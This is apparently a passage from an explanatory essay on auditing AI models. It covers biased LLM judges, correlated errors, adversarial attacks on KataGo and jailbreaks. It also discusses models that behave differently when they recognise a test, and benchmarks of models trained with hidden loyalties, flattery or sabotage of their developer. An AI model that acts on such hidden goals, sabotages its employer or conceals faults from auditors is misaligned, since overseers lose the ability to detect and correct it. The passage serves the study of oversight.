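In one study, nine language models acted as judges, grading other models' written answers to exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for each model's real accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B rated the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama 3.1 70B as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the exam, 51% to 41%.

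They then compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions explained little of this overlap. Goel and colleagues worry that, as people find mistakes harder to spot and hand the checking to AI models, those models will increasingly share the blind spots of the systems they check.

That seems to favour a weaker auditor, or at least a different one. Goel and colleagues found some support for this when they trained larger models on answers from smaller ones. The smaller models had already specialised in each task and were on average 4.1 percentage points more accurate than the untrained larger models. Training raised the larger models' accuracy by 7.4 points, which put them ahead of the smaller ones. They gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes had differed more. The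 small model answered some questions correctly that the larger model got wrong even after training on correct answers. When trained on the small model's answers instead, the larger model got 42% of those questions right.

So a smaller model can correctly answer questions that a larger one gets wrong. But these were ordinary multiple-choice questions, and the larger models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. The overlap in mistakes is also a correlation among existing models, and a developer might be able to reduce it by training an auditor to make different mistakes. A weaker model won't necessarily make different mistakes, as the example of Qwen2.5-7B and its larger relative suggests.

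### What does an induced failure reveal?

A real failure may still reveal little about how the target behaves in ordinary use. KataGo still plays Go well despite its defeats, and an opponent who doesn't know the ring strategy will probably never see the weakness. The defeats matter to anyone who relies on KataGo when someone else has a reason to make it lose.

The same goes for language models. A jailbreak that gets dangerous instructions from a model is direct evidence that criminals could get them too, because they can try the same thing. But if a model turns to sabotage after a long conversation that led it there, that is much weaker evidence that it would sabotage its employer without encouragement, because the auditor may have created the behaviour it was looking for.

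The outcome can also depend on how the overseer prepares the auditor. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 tried to elicit three kinds of behaviour from Grok 4.5 and a smaller open model. The background material the auditors received could change what they elicited. The researchers analysed each pair of auditor and target separately because either model can change the direction of the conversation. A failure rate from such an audit therefore reflects the auditor and its preparation as well as the target.

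Targets may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so Anthropic has tried to make Petri's simulated conversations look more like real use. In a post about automated safety research, the company cautions that tests such as Petri's are only a substitute for measuring misbehaviour in the real world.

Control over the target also lets an overseer repeat a failed conversation and remove one element at a time, such as the pressure to finish a task or the false claim of authority, to see which one caused the failure. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test when they made a one-stone change to a ring position. If the failure remains after most of the pressure is gone, it is more likely to occur in ordinary use.

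### When the search finds nothing

An audit that finds no failures is even harder to interpret. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate |
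| --- | --- |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

After 300 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be about 1%. If people made a million similar attempts, up to about 10,000 could succeed.

The calculation also applies only to attempts like those in the test. KataGo's May 2024 network won all 200 test games against the gift attacker, so that attacker's true win rate was probably below 1.5%, but the large-ring attacker beat the same network in most games. It found failures in positions the gift attacker never reached, so no number of extra games against the gift attacker would have revealed them.

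Even the same attacker can improve with training. Tseng and colleagues report that a retrained KataGo never lost to the original ring attacker, but further training raised the attacker's win rate to 92%, with 8% as much computation as the defence had used. An attacker that learns during the test, as GPT-Red does, also breaks the assumption that attempts are independent, because each attempt builds on the earlier ones.

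An overseer can learn more from an audit that finds nothing by first measuring how often such audits miss real faults. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain hidden fault, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects the fault 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 5%. With a 30% detection rate, the chance falls only to about 15%.

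An overseer can estimate the detection rate by planting faults deliberately. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or flattery of the user. It uses two methods to create each behaviour, then trains the models to two different degrees to conceal it. An overseer can run a weak auditor on these models and count the behaviours it finds before relying on it to audit a model with unknown faults.

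Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own auditing methods in this way. A person working with an automated auditor examined two harmless models and three that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company. The person and the auditor identified all three saboteurs and accused neither harmless model. But with only three saboteurs, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% at the same level of confidence. The researchers also had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the test does not show how well the audit would work against a more capable model that tried to conceal its sabotage.
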